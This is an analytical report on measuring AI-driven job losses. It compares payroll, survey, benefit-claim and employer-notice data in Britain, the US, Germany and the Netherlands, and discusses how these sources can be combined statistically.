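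Bouke Klein Teeselink, who has studied generative AI's effects on UK employment, argues in Social Science International's interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* that if AI does the tasks on which beginners learn, fewer people will become experts. That loss would not appear in unemployment figures for years.

### Do records find effects that surveys miss?

The ADP results have encouraged the view that payroll records reveal what household surveys cannot. If that were generally true, studies using records would find an effect and studies using surveys would not. They don't divide that way:

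| Study | Data | What it measures | Result for exposed workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Survey | Unemployment and new jobs | No extra unemployment; slower hiring of the young |
| Ahn and Carollo | Surveys | Moves into and between jobs | Larger falls |
| Serôdio | Survey | Employment, all ages | Faster growth, which began before ChatGPT |
| Frank and colleagues | Benefit records | Claims after losing a job | Rise that began before ChatGPT |
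| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll records | Employment by age | 19% shortfall at ages 22 to 25 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Survey linked to records | Earnings, hours and employment | No effect of adoption |

The studies agree more when they measure the same outcome. Studies of hiring or young people's employment mostly find a decline, whether they use surveys or records. Studies of unemployment, benefit claims or employment at all ages mostly find no change that they can attribute to AI. These findings could both result from firms no longer hiring beginners.

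Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested the claim directly. They compared ADP with the American Community Survey, a large annual survey of US households. Both sources gave the change in young people's employment between 2022 and 2024, and the researchers calculated the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

| | ADP payrolls | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points (−5.5 to +1.1) |
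| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points (−35.3 to −7.2) |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points (+10.4 to +38.6) |

Across all sectors combined, the survey found almost no gap. The ADP payroll figure is far outside the survey's margin of error, so sampling error does not explain the difference. In professional, information and financial services, the survey found nearly the same gap as the payrolls. The disagreement is concentrated in education, health and public administration.

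Part of the difference from ADP's result may come from the survey. The US Census Bureau changed how it estimates migration before weighting the 2024 results, and advised people to compare percentages instead of totals. Without weights, the survey's gap across all sectors widens from 2.2 to 4.7 points, but it is still much smaller than ADP's.

The other part probably comes from ADP's sample. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and the sample includes only those that survived the whole period. Their staff are also more likely to work in exposed occupations. If small new firms outside the sample hired the graduates whom ADP's clients turned away, ADP's records would show a job loss that did not occur in the economy as a whole. Although these payrolls are administrative records, they are not a random sample of firms, so they are not necessarily representative.

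Surveys with too few respondents miss effects. In the monthly CPS, which is much smaller than the annual survey, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found mostly noise when they split young workers by occupation. The LFS has the same problem.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the ideal source would be frequent records of everyone's employment, with age and occupation.

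## Counting AI layoffs from employers' own statements

A complete record of everyone's job would still not show why an employer cut a post. Employers usually know the reason, and some must notify a government before large redundancies, while others explain the cuts to investors. Adding up these statements may be the most direct way to count jobs lost to AI, but firms have motives to overstate AI's role in some settings and understate it in others. The count would also miss people whom firms decided not to hire, because employers don't file notices about them.

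### The British redundancy notice

An employer in Great Britain that proposes to make 20 or more people redundant at one site within 90 days must send the government an HR1 form. The form is due at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if 100 or more jobs are at risk, and a court can fine an employer that fails to send it.

On an older paper version, the Insolvency Service's *Advance notification of redundancies*, employers ticked one or more of seven reasons:

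- lower demand for products or services
- completion of all or part of a contract
- transfer of work to another site or employer
- introduction of new technology, plant or machinery
- changes in work methods or organisation
- insolvency
- other

None of these reasons is specific to AI. "New technology" comes closest, but it covers packing robots as well as chatbots. The insurer that lost customers and then used AI to answer some of the remaining calls could tick new technology, lower demand, changed work methods or all three. If it paid a contractor whose AI answers the phones, it could tick transfer of work instead.

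A digital form has replaced the paper one. According to the Redundancy Payments Service's *Advanced Notification of Redundancies*, an August 2025 set of answers to employers' questions, the new form adds one reason for redundancy, a change in the supply chain or the loss of a supply contract. It also drops the breakdown by occupational group. The paper form had separate totals for clerical, professional, managerial and technical staff, among others. Those groups were crude, but a notice with 40 clerical redundancies and new technology given as a reason would have been a useful lead for anyone studying AI.

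The figures count planned redundancies. Employers give their best estimate or a worst case, so a firm that proposes 120 redundancies, finds other posts for 30 people and loses 15 more to resignations still appears as 120. Employers must also file when they plan to change staff contracts. The ONS removes those cases from its series, while the Insolvency Service leaves them in. Northern Ireland has a separate system in which employers report both proposed and confirmed redundancies, and the Department for the Economy's *Redundancy background information* treats the confirmed total as the better guide to job losses.

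### How the notices compare with the survey

The ONS found that the notices and the LFS redundancy estimate followed a similar trend from 2019 to the start of 2022, with the survey lagging slightly, and that both reached record lows in December 2021. It expected its notice data to be available a month before the survey figures.

The totals are further apart. GPA's *[UK] Employment Rights Bill and AI adoption contribute to increased job losses* (2025) cites the law firm TWM Solicitors, which counted 3,715 mass dismissal programmes in a year, with 267,800 proposed job cuts, or 72 per programme on average. The LFS estimate of 114,000 redundancies in May to July 2026 equals about 456,000 a year. The periods differ and the survey estimate has a wide margin of error, but even if all the proposed cuts had gone ahead, they would have made up only half to three quarters of redundancies at that rate.

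Most of the others were probably too small to need a notice. A chain that treats its ten branches as separate sites could dismiss 19 people at each, 190 in total, without filing a notice. The copywriter and the insurance clerk would be missing too if their employers let only a few people go.

GPA's headline links the rise in notices to AI and new employment law. A count of notices cannot support either explanation, because it does not separate notices caused by AI or the new law from those caused by weak sales or the end of a contract.

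### Surveys of firms

Researchers can also survey firms directly, including small ones and those that have stopped hiring. In August 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked businesses in its region about AI. Its blog, Liberty Street Economics, reported that AI use had risen notably over the year, but very few firms had laid anyone off because of it. Firms were more likely to retrain staff than to lay them off. Some had scaled back hiring because of AI, while others had recruited people who could use it. Firms expected more layoffs and more cuts to hiring plans in the future.

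These answers fit the payroll evidence of slower hiring, but they show the share of firms affected, not the share of jobs. If 2 per cent of firms report AI layoffs, the number of people laid off could be trivial or very large, depending on whether those firms are corner shops or banks.

In Britain, the ONS asks firms whether they use AI in its Business Insights and Conditions Survey. CMS's *AI and the workforce* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a government request for businesses to share data with the AI Economics Institute on how AI is changing roles, skills and employment levels. Taking part is voluntary, so firms with good news may be the most likely to respond, which would create a bias similar to non-response bias in the LFS.

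### New York's checkbox

American employers give notice of mass layoffs under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws. The federal law applies to employers with at least 100 staff that lay off 50 or more at one site. New York's lower threshold applies to employers with at least 50 full-time staff that lay off 25 full-time employees who make up at least a third of a site's workforce, or 250 in total, according to *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* from SHRM, a professional body for human resources managers.

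In March 2025 New York added a checkbox to its layoff notice form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick it must name the technology. After nearly a year the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering almost 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* No employer had ticked the box, and that was still true in May 2026.

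Chance is an unlikely explanation. If each employer had a probability q of ticking the box, the probability that none of n employers would do so is:

probability of no ticks = (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 2 per cent and n at 162, this probability is about 4 per cent. So either AI contributed to fewer than about one in 50 of these employers' layoffs, or some employers left the box blank when they should have ticked it.

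National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) explains why they might. The state added the box without amending the law, so employers may not know whether they must answer. They may also be unsure whether their software counts as automation, or whether AI must be the only cause. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb says that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

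The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan instead counts the blank boxes among the evidence that firms are "AI-washing" layoffs, or presenting ordinary cuts as the result of AI. The blank boxes are weak evidence on their own, because a firm that really had replaced staff with AI would also leave the box blank if it feared lawsuits or bad publicity.

### The Challenger tally

The most widely reported count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month and groups them by the reasons employers give. It has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

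| | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Cuts attributed to AI rose by 160 per cent over the year, while all announced cuts fell by 41 per cent. The figures for all cuts are from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the AI figures are from Giella and from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

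The monthly figures are erratic. November's AI total was more than 16 times October's, so October's was at most about 1,300. One large company can cause a jump like that. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. According to 中财网, the cuts would come through automation. Consumer products firms announced 16,807 cuts that month, the most since at least 2012, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790. The company's plan probably accounts for most of both figures.

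The tally records such cuts in the month they are announced. If 15,000 jobs disappeared evenly over four years, employment would fall by only about 310 a month. Companies can also abandon multi-year plans, or carry them out by not replacing people who leave. The same problem would arise in Britain, where BT said in 2023 that it would cut 55,000 jobs by 2030 and replace 10,000 of them with AI.

### Announced cuts and all job losses

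Most people who lose a job never appear in an announcement. In 2025 the US government's monthly survey of staff turnover estimated about 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals a month, and a little over 5 million separations of all kinds, including resignations and retirements. The 692,510 announced cuts that Challenger counted in 11 months average 63,000 a month, less than 4 per cent of layoffs and dismissals. The cuts attributed to AI average about 13,000 a month, which is less than 1 per cent of layoffs and dismissals and about 0.25 per cent of all separations.

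If all 142,393 people had lost their jobs and not found another, the US unemployment rate, which was 4.1 per cent in October, would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. The tally is therefore compatible with the stable totals in household surveys, even if every company told the truth.

The count of layoffs that employers attribute to AI cannot be scaled up to the whole economy. Applying AI's 21 per cent share of announced cuts to all layoffs would give more than 350,000 a month. But technology firms announced 26 per cent of this year's cuts and employ a far smaller share of workers, and there is no reason to think that restaurants, for example, cite AI as often as technology firms do.

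British redundancy notices also miss most job endings. Redundancies in the Labour Force Survey run at about 38,000 a month, or about 4 per cent of the roughly one million payroll jobs that end each month for all reasons. Even if employers always filled it in correctly, a box for AI on the HR1, the form they use to notify the government of planned redundancies, would cover only part of that 4 per cent.

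### Why the errors do not cancel out

Companies often describe the same job cuts differently to different audiences. Fortune (2024) reported that the chief executive of the delivery company UPS said new technology, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. A spokesperson later said AI was not replacing workers. Investors like to hear that a company can do more with fewer people, but staff and politicians don't. Other firms are more open, such as Oracle, whose annual report says that using AI has reduced its workforce, according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*.

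The effect on a count depends on both kinds of error:

reported AI cuts = s × A + f × (L − A)

L is the number of cuts, and A is the number that AI caused. Firms attribute a share s of those to AI correctly, and a share f of the other cuts to AI wrongly. The figures below are invented, with 1,000 cuts each time:

| | Caused by AI (A) | Correctly attributed (s) | Wrongly attributed (f) | Reported |
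|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50% | 5% | 95 |
| AI's effect doubles | 200 | 50% | 5% | 140 |
| Blaming AI becomes fashionable | 100 | 50% | 15% | 185 |
| AI's effect doubles, but firms grow wary | 200 | 20% | 5% | 80 |

The starting count is nearly right only because its errors happen to offset each other. Almost half of the 95 reported cuts had nothing to do with AI. The count then rises most when AI's effect is unchanged and falls when that effect has doubled. Challenger's increase from 5 to 21 per cent could come from more displacement, a change in what companies find it useful to say, or both.

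The formula also leaves out people whom firms never hired. Liya Palagashvili, of the Mercatus think tank, told a Senate subcommittee that the figures for young workers in exposed occupations fit slower hiring better than layoffs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). If she is right, layoff notices cover the smaller part of AI's effect on jobs.

### Making firms report

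Several American laws and bills would replace voluntary statements with a legal duty. Their status at the start of December 2026 was:

| Measure | What employers must report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs in a WARN notice are connected to AI | In force since October |
| California's SB 951 | Mass layoffs, relocations or terminations caused by AI or other automation | Signed in September, not yet in force |
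| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Yearly estimates of jobs eliminated, added or left unfilled because of AI | Passed by the legislature, awaiting the governor |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, for a public report by the US Department of Labor | Before both houses of Congress |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff | Before the Senate |

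The Clarity Act, the main federal proposal, would cover federal agencies as well as companies. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026. The PREPARE Act would add questions about AI to federal surveys.

Supporters argue that only employers hold this information and that legislators need it before they can design a response. The argument is strongest for New York's bill, because it covers unfilled jobs as well as layoffs. The accountancy firm that did not open its trainee post would have to include that post in an estimate, which no British or American source does now. The bill applies to listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, so it would also cover gradual cuts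 that never reach a WARN threshold. California's law will miss those cuts because it does not change its thresholds, as Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes.

Businesses object to the extra work. British firms fear that the voluntary request for data could lead to heavier requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul, who has until the end of 2026 to decide on New York's bill, has vetoed other AI bills under business pressure, according to the CHRO Association's *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*. Opponents also worry about penalties. An early version of the New York bill included a tax, and Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who worked on the revision, told the National Law Review that companies should not be penalised for adopting productive technology. There is a strong argument for keeping taxes separate from reporting, since a firm that owes money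 for each job loss it attributes to AI will attribute as few as it can.

The more serious objection is that firms may not know how many jobs they have lost to AI. The insurer that lost both customers and call handlers could truthfully report either 48 or 60, and a legal duty to report would not settle which figure to use. A firm estimating how many trainees it would have hired without AI has even less evidence.

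Firms could report facts more reliably than causes. A second New York bill would require employers to describe the tasks they are automating and name the supplier of the AI system. An inspector could check those details, along with how many posts the firm cut in each occupation and how many trainees it hired this year and last. In Britain, the government could restore the occupational breakdown to the HR1 form and split "new technology" into AI and other technology. Researchers would still have to estimate how many of the jobs would have been lost without AI.

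## Combining sources and comparing countries

Surveys, benefit records, payrolls and employers' statements each leave out people whom another source includes, so statisticians have tried to combine them. The ONS did this hurriedly in autumn 2023, when it used payrolls and benefit claims to extend earlier survey figures. Dutch statisticians have developed a more formal method. Both methods assume that claims and unemployment move together, but that relationship can break down, and it differs between countries.

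### The stopgap figures of 2023

When the ONS suspended the LFS estimates in October 2023, it produced figures for June to August by applying growth rates from administrative records to the survey results for April to June, a method it described that November. It assumed that employment had grown at the same rate as the number of payrolled employees, and unemployment at the same rate as the Claimant Count. It counted the rest of the population as inactive.

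For unemployment the calculation was:

unemployment = previous unemployment × (average claimants now / average claimants before)

Each average covered three months, to match the survey. Suppose the survey found 1,400,000 unemployed people, and the average number of claimants then rose by 2 per cent, from 1,500,000 to 1,530,000. The unemployment estimate would also rise by 2 per cent, to 1,428,000. The ONS did the calculation separately for each age group. Very few 16- and 17-year-olds can claim, so for them it used the growth in claims among people aged 18 to 24.

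This method could track changes but not correct the starting level. Only 14.6 per cent of selected households responded in April to June 2023, and any bias in that quarter's figures carried over into every later quarter's.

The payroll half of the method also assumed that self-employment grew as fast as payrolls. Self-employed people have historically made up 12 to 15 per cent of workers. If payrolls grew by 1 per cent while self-employment shrank by 1 per cent, and 13 per cent of workers were self-employed, true employment growth would be only 0.74 per cent. With 33 million people in work, the method would overstate employment by about 86,000. It calculated inactivity as the remainder, so it would understate inactivity by the same number.

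The ONS accepted that the Claimant Count included far more people in work than it would have liked. But it judged that changes in the count were a much better guide to changes in unemployment than they had been in the previous decade, because the move to Universal Credit and the pandemic had mostly stopped distorting it. It also expected to need the method only briefly, so a disruptive change in benefit rules was unlikely in that time.

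### How the stopgap compared with the survey

In February 2024 the ONS brought back the survey, with new weights based on more recent population estimates. The two sets of unemployment rates overlap for a few months:

| Period in 2023 | Stopgap | Reweighted survey |
|---|---|---|
| June to August | 4.2% | about 4.2% |
| August to October | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| September to November | 4.2% | 3.9% |

The first stopgap rate comes from the ONS release of 24 October 2023, and the later comparisons come from MNI's *UK Unemployment Revised Lower*. The first survey rate is calculated from the ONS figure for September to November, which was 0.3 percentage points lower than three months before. The survey rate was 3.8 per cent in October to December, according to *What Can We Learn From the New Labour Force Survey Figures?* by NIESR, an economic research institute.

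The two series started at the same rate, then the survey rate fell while the stopgap stayed the same. The two methods disagreed by more than the table shows because the stopgap still used the old weights. The new weights alone had raised the survey's unemployment rate by 0.1 to 0.2 points in most periods. On the old weights, the survey rate for September to November would have been about 3.7 or 3.8 per cent, which is 0.4 or 0.5 points below the stopgap.

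The survey may have been wrong. It showed unemployment falling by 97,000 over three months, when its sample was little more than half its present size. Scaling up the 2026 margin of error for the smaller sample gives about 137,000 either way, so the fall could have been due to chance. The ONS itself advised caution about the survey's recent volatility.

The employment figures differed more. For June to August, the stopgap gave an employment rate of 75.7 per cent and an inactivity rate of 20.9 per cent, while the reweighted survey implies about 74.8 and 21.9 per cent. The new weights account for somewhat more than half of the employment gap and about half of the inactivity gap. The ONS's later study of linked survey and payroll records found that the published employment rate was 0.8 points too low in early 2024. The stopgap's employment rate was therefore probably closer to the truth, but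 partly by luck, because some of its higher level came from out-of-date weights.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of experimental Labour Market Statistics* (2023) supported labelling the figures experimental but criticised the ONS for explaining too little. The ONS had not recalculated earlier years with the new method, so users could not see how it would have performed in the past. The regulator also found it unclear whether the method met international standards or allowed comparison with other countries. The October release had no figures for the UK's countries and regions, which caused particular problems for the Scottish and Welsh governments. The ONS added these figures in November. However, neither payroll nor claims data could supply the survey's detail on occupation.

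The ONS did not keep the method. It pointed out that starting one period earlier or later could have changed the results, and that claims do not measure unemployment as the ILO defines it. Three months later, the government raised the earnings threshold for UC claimants, which added about 120,000 people to the Claimant Count. If the ONS had still been using the method, that change would have raised measured unemployment by nearly 8 per cent, and the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points, without anyone losing a job.

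### The Dutch model

The stopgap replaced the survey's measure of change with the growth in claims. A better method would use both, weighted by reliability. Harvey and Chung proposed combining the LFS and the Claimant Count this way for Britain in 2000, and researchers at Statistics Netherlands have since developed the idea.

Like the British survey, the Dutch one interviews households five times at quarterly intervals and has too small a sample for reliable monthly estimates. Until 2010 Statistics Netherlands also published three-month averages every month. It then switched to a state-space model, which treats true unemployment as an unseen quantity that changes over time and estimates it from imperfect measurements. *Estimating monthly Labour Force Figures during the COVID-19 pandemic in the Netherlands* (van den Brakel, Souren and Krieg, 2021) describes the official version, which uses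 only survey data and corrects for differences between the five interviews, because households report more unemployment at the first one.

The extended model adds claims. In simplified form, with U for the trend in unemployment and C for the trend in claims, it has two equations for the measurements:

survey estimateₜ = Uₜ + seasonal effect + survey error

claimantsₜ = Cₜ + seasonal effect + noise

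Each trend then has its own monthly growth, g for unemployment and h for claims:

Uₜ₊₁ = Uₜ + gₜ and gₜ₊₁ = gₜ + uₜ

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ + hₜ and hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + vₜ

The terms u and v are unpredictable changes in growth. If unemployment has been rising by 2,000 a month and starts rising by 5,000, u is 3,000 that month. The only link between the two trends is the correlation between u and v, called ρ (rho). The levels of unemployment and claims can be far apart, as long as their growth speeds up and slows down at the same times.

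Each month, a procedure called the Kalman filter predicts both trends from past data and then adjusts the predictions to the new data. It gives the survey less weight when the sampling error is large. When claims grow unexpectedly fast, it raises its estimate of unemployment growth by an amount that depends on ρ.

### Why the correlation has to be high

If statisticians knew v exactly and had no other information, their best estimate of u would be:

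estimate of u = ρ × (σᵤ / σᵥ) × v

Here σᵤ and σᵥ are the typical sizes of the two changes. In *A dynamic factor model approach to incorporate Big Data* (2019), Schiavoni, Palm and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.918, σᵤ at about 2,780 people and σᵥ at about 3,490 for the Netherlands. These values give a multiplier of 0.73, so if claims growth speeds up by 10,000 a month, the estimate of unemployment growth rises by 7,300 a month before the survey data are taken into account.

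Claims leave a share 1 − ρ² of the variance in u unexplained, where ρ is the correlation between the two. This share falls slowly at first as ρ rises, so a moderate correlation of 0.6 still leaves 64 per cent unexplained.

Schiavoni and colleagues tested the point with simulated data, in which a group of related series became available before the main one. They measured the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the estimates and the truth, and compared it with a model that did not use the extra series:

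| Correlation (ρ) | Variance left unexplained (1 − ρ²) | Change in error, level | Change in error, monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | +2% | +2% |
| 0.6 | 64% | −3% | −19% |
| 0.8 | 36% | −10% | −41% |
| 0.9 | 19% | −16% | −57% |
| 0.99 | 2% | −28% | −80% |

The extra data made the estimates slightly worse at a correlation of 0.2. The estimate of the level improved only a little until the correlation passed about 0.8.

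### What the Netherlands gained

On real Dutch data from January 2004 to May 2019, adding claims data cut the mean squared error of the unemployment trend by 13 per cent. The cut was 18 per cent for estimates made before that month's survey results arrived. Mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to sample size, so a 13 per cent cut is equivalent to a sample about 15 per cent larger. That is a useful gain from data the government already collects, but a survey that misses 50,000 displaced workers would still miss them.

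Dutch claims and survey results for a given month come out at about the same time, so claims could not give an early estimate of unemployment. In Britain, the Claimant Count covers a later month than the survey estimates published with it, so it might help more in estimating unemployment for the most recent months.

Google search data are available sooner than survey or claims data. Schiavoni and colleagues started with more than a hundred search terms, including the Dutch for "job search" and "unemployment benefits", kept the 39 that best matched past changes in unemployment and combined them into a single series. Using both claims and searches cut the error in the estimated trend by 20 per cent, and by 23 per cent for estimates made before the survey results were available. Searches could in principle capture displaced workers who look for jobs without claiming benefits. But people increasingly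 ask chatbots questions they used to type into Google, so AI may weaken the link between searches and unemployment.

All of these gains are the model's own calculations of its error. They assume that the correlation is right and constant, but the next Dutch study found that it changes.

### When claims and unemployment separate

In *Time-varying state correlations in state space models* (2021), Schiavoni, Koopman and colleagues let the correlation change from month to month, using data from January 2004 to March 2020. It was high at the start, fell from 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis, and rose again from 2013. By 2017 it was back near its earlier level. Dutch unemployment benefit lasted at most three years and two months, and many people qualified for less, so people still out of work when their benefit ended dropped out of the claims figures but not the survey.

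The same thing happened in Britain, where people reached the six-month limit on contribution-based JSA after the recession. A smaller drop in the Dutch correlation came some months after benefit law changed in February 2015. The delay was probably because new rules often apply only to new claims.

A model with a fixed correlation took about four years to reflect the divergence between claims and survey unemployment that began in 2010, because each new month was a small part of a long record. During that time, its estimates differed noticeably from those of the survey-only model. A model that let the correlation change over time stayed closer to the survey, but its estimate of the correlation was erratic, partly because of estimation error. Its margins of error were also wider in those years, which better reflected the uncertainty. A fixed correlation makes the combined estimate look precise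 even after claims have stopped tracking unemployment.

### The test of 2020

The Dutch lockdown began on 16 March 2020 and stopped face-to-face interviews. About 40 per cent of households assigned to these interviews normally took part, but only 22 per cent did in March. Unemployment was also about to rise, so van den Brakel and colleagues had to separate the effect of a change in who answered from a real change in the labour market. The usual method adds a term to the model for a sudden shift in the survey's results, but here that term would have absorbed part of the real rise in unemployment because both changes happened at once.

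They had about eight years of earlier data, so they calculated two sets of estimates for that period, one with the face-to-face households and one without. The difference showed how much leaving out those households usually changed the estimates. Claims, which had a correlation above 0.95 with survey unemployment, helped make that comparison more precise. The data for households in their first interview ended in March 2020, so this step did not require claims to track unemployment during the lockdown. Claims also provided a check on March, when survey unemployment changed by about as much as expected from claims.

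Before using the method, the researchers tested it on a simulated rise in unemployment. They added 30,000 unemployed people to the real data in the first month, 60,000 in the second, and so on up to 120,000. After four months, the adjusted estimates were within about 4,000 of those from complete data. An alternative that relied on households' later interviews was off by 9,000 to 18,000. The chosen method still depended on the assumption that the lockdown had not changed the difference between households interviewed face to face and the rest, which the researchers could not test until interviewing resumed in September.

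The official model also reacted too slowly to the sudden turn, so the researchers had to adapt it. Its trend is deliberately smooth, which suppresses random variation in normal times. If many firms cut jobs because of AI in the same few months, the model would at first count part of the rise in unemployment as survey error.

In Britain, the Claimant Count rose by 1.0 million between March and April 2020, while survey unemployment rose by about 40,000. A model that relied on claims throughout 2020, with a fixed correlation of 0.9, would have treated most of the rise in claims as a surge in unemployment. Its estimate would have been a better guide to lost work than the official rate, but wrong as a measure of ILO unemployment.

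### Rule changes and new kinds of job loser

A change in benefit rules is the easier problem, because statisticians know the date in advance. They can add a one-off shift in claims to the model, as the Dutch do for redesigns of their survey. This fails if a wave of job losses arrives in the same month, because the model cannot separate the two effects on claims, the same problem as in the lockdown. Running the old and new rules side by side would solve this, as DWP's Alternative Claimant Count partly did during the move to Universal Credit.

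Displacement by AI could weaken the correlation without a clear date for the change. Suppose employers decline to hire 100,000 graduates and, using the invented shares from earlier in this report, unemployment rises by 55,000 and claims by 15,000. With the Dutch multiplier of 0.73, claims alone would imply a rise of about 11,000. The survey would show 55,000, but its margin of error on a quarterly change is 101,000, so the model would at first treat much of the difference as chance. The combined estimate would then be further from the truth than the survey alone.

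Low-paid workers on shorter hours would cause the opposite error. If 100,000 of them added 45,000 to claims and 15,000 to unemployment, the rise in unemployment estimated from claims would be 33,000.

Statisticians can guard against this by running the model with and without claims data, as Schiavoni and colleagues did. If the two estimates diverge for several months, there has been a change in who claims. The comparison would be more informative by age group than for the whole country, because graduates and mid-career workers differ so much in whether they can claim.

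### Germany, Britain and the United States

Survey unemployment is much easier to compare between countries than benefit claims, because most countries use the ILO definition. Claims counts depend on national benefit rules, which differ widely between countries such as Germany and the United States.

German news reports usually give registered unemployment, the number of people registered as unemployed with the Federal Employment Agency. A registered person can work up to 15 hours a week and does not have to receive benefits. The American equivalent of the claims count covers people receiving unemployment insurance. To qualify, they must have earned enough in a recent job and usually must have lost it through no fault of their own. Most states pay the benefit for up to 26 weeks.

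The figures for 2024 show the effect. The German and American ones are approximate annual averages from national statistics, and the British ones are from the summer:

| Country | Unemployed in the survey | Registered or claiming | Registered or claiming per 100 unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.5 million | 2.8 million | about 190 |
| United Kingdom | 1.48 million | 1.79 million | about 120 |
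| United States | 6.8 million | 1.8 million | about 26 |

In the records, Germany had a million more unemployed people than the United States, but in the surveys it had fewer than a quarter as many. Researchers also cannot use these ratios to convert one country's claims into another's, because the people who lose work to AI may not resemble the average unemployed person.

In Germany, the graduate whom an accountancy firm did not hire could register as unemployed even if he received no money. In Britain, he could claim Universal Credit if he had little savings and no high-earning partner, though many graduates don't claim it. In the United States, he could not claim unemployment insurance without a recent job. The young man in Leeds with a 12-hour bar job would be included in the German register and the British Claimant Count, but all three countries' surveys would count him as employed.

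American claims data do have the advantage of speed. The government publishes new claims every week, five days after the week ends, so a sudden wave of layoffs would appear there long before it appeared in the British or German figures. The claims data would still miss slower hiring.

Even the survey rates are not perfectly comparable. The latest are 4.6 per cent for Britain in July to September 2026 and 4.1 per cent for the United States in October. The American survey counts people on temporary layoff as unemployed even if they are not looking for work, whereas the British survey counted furloughed staff as employed. This had little effect on the rates in most years. But in April 2020 the American rate exceeded 14 per cent while the British one stayed near 4 per cent, although employers in both countries had sent millions of people home.

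### What a comparison of AI's effects would need

To compare AI's effects across countries, researchers need a common definition of unemployment and a way to identify the same kinds of worker in each country. Britain, Germany and the United States each use their own list of occupations. Most countries can convert their codes to the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), but the categories do not match one to one.

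Many exposure scores start from a list of American tasks, so converting American occupation codes to British ones also changes the scores. Suppose one British occupation covers two American ones, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4. If three quarters of the American workers in these two occupations work in the first, weighting by American employment gives the British occupation a score of 0.7. If only a quarter of the British workers do that job, the correct score is 0.5. A researcher who used the American weights could put the occupation in the most exposed group when it belonged in the middle.

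The cut-off score has to be the same too, because the most exposed fifth of workers may have much higher scores in a country with many office jobs than elsewhere. A fixed score would identify similar jobs in each country, though the groups would differ in size. Researchers would also need to know how much firms in each country use AI, because a difference in job losses might only mean that one country adopted it sooner.

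Similar job losses can appear in different countries' unemployment figures at different times because the surveys cover different periods and notice requirements vary. The American survey covers a single week each month, while the British headline figure averages three months. German employers may have to give long-serving employees up to seven months' notice, while the statutory minimum in Britain is never more than 12 weeks. Most American workers have no general right to notice outside mass layoffs. If firms in all three countries decided on the same day to replace staff with AI, the American figures would probably change first, even if the eventual losses were identical.

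Germany also pays part of the wages of staff whose employers cut their hours during a temporary fall in demand. Those workers still count as employed in the survey. The scheme should matter less for permanent job losses, but an employer may not know at first whether a fall in demand is temporary. A comparison therefore needs data on hours as well as employment, both broken down by age because the strongest American evidence concerns people aged 22 to 25.

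Changes to the surveys also cause problems, as the European redesign of 2021 did for one estimate of AI's effect on jobs. If Britain switches to the Transformed Labour Force Survey in November 2027, that would create a similar break in comparisons with its neighbours.

### Official plans

The ONS is working on ways to combine its labour market sources, which would also help to measure AI's effects. In one project, it is working with the Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence (ESCoE), a research centre, on how to judge the direction of change when sources disagree. ESCoE's *Reconciling estimates of employment rates* describes a plan to combine several sources into one estimate of employment. The researchers say the approach could extend to unemployment and inactivity, and that other countries' statistics offices could use it.

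Combining sources is easier for employment than for unemployment because payrolls cover most workers. The Resolution Foundation's *Estimates of UK employment* combines other sources to estimate how many people are in work, but its method cannot produce an independent unemployment rate because no administrative record shows whether someone has looked for a job in the past four weeks. The ONS has also tested estimates of people's labour market status from administrative data alone. These showed potential for local authorities, but the ONS said they were of limited use for policy. Combining sources has gone further for productivity. In September 2026 the ONS introduced a new method for calculating productivity that, according to McKeown and Ayoubkhani, uses the best parts of several labour market sources.

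The British government's most direct effort is asking firms to voluntarily tell the AI Economics Institute how AI is changing their staffing. In the United States, the proposed AI Workforce PREPARE Act would add questions on AI to federal surveys, and the Australian government already monitors employment in occupations exposed to AI. Each country has its own questions or groupings, and unless they coordinate these, the results will not be directly comparable.

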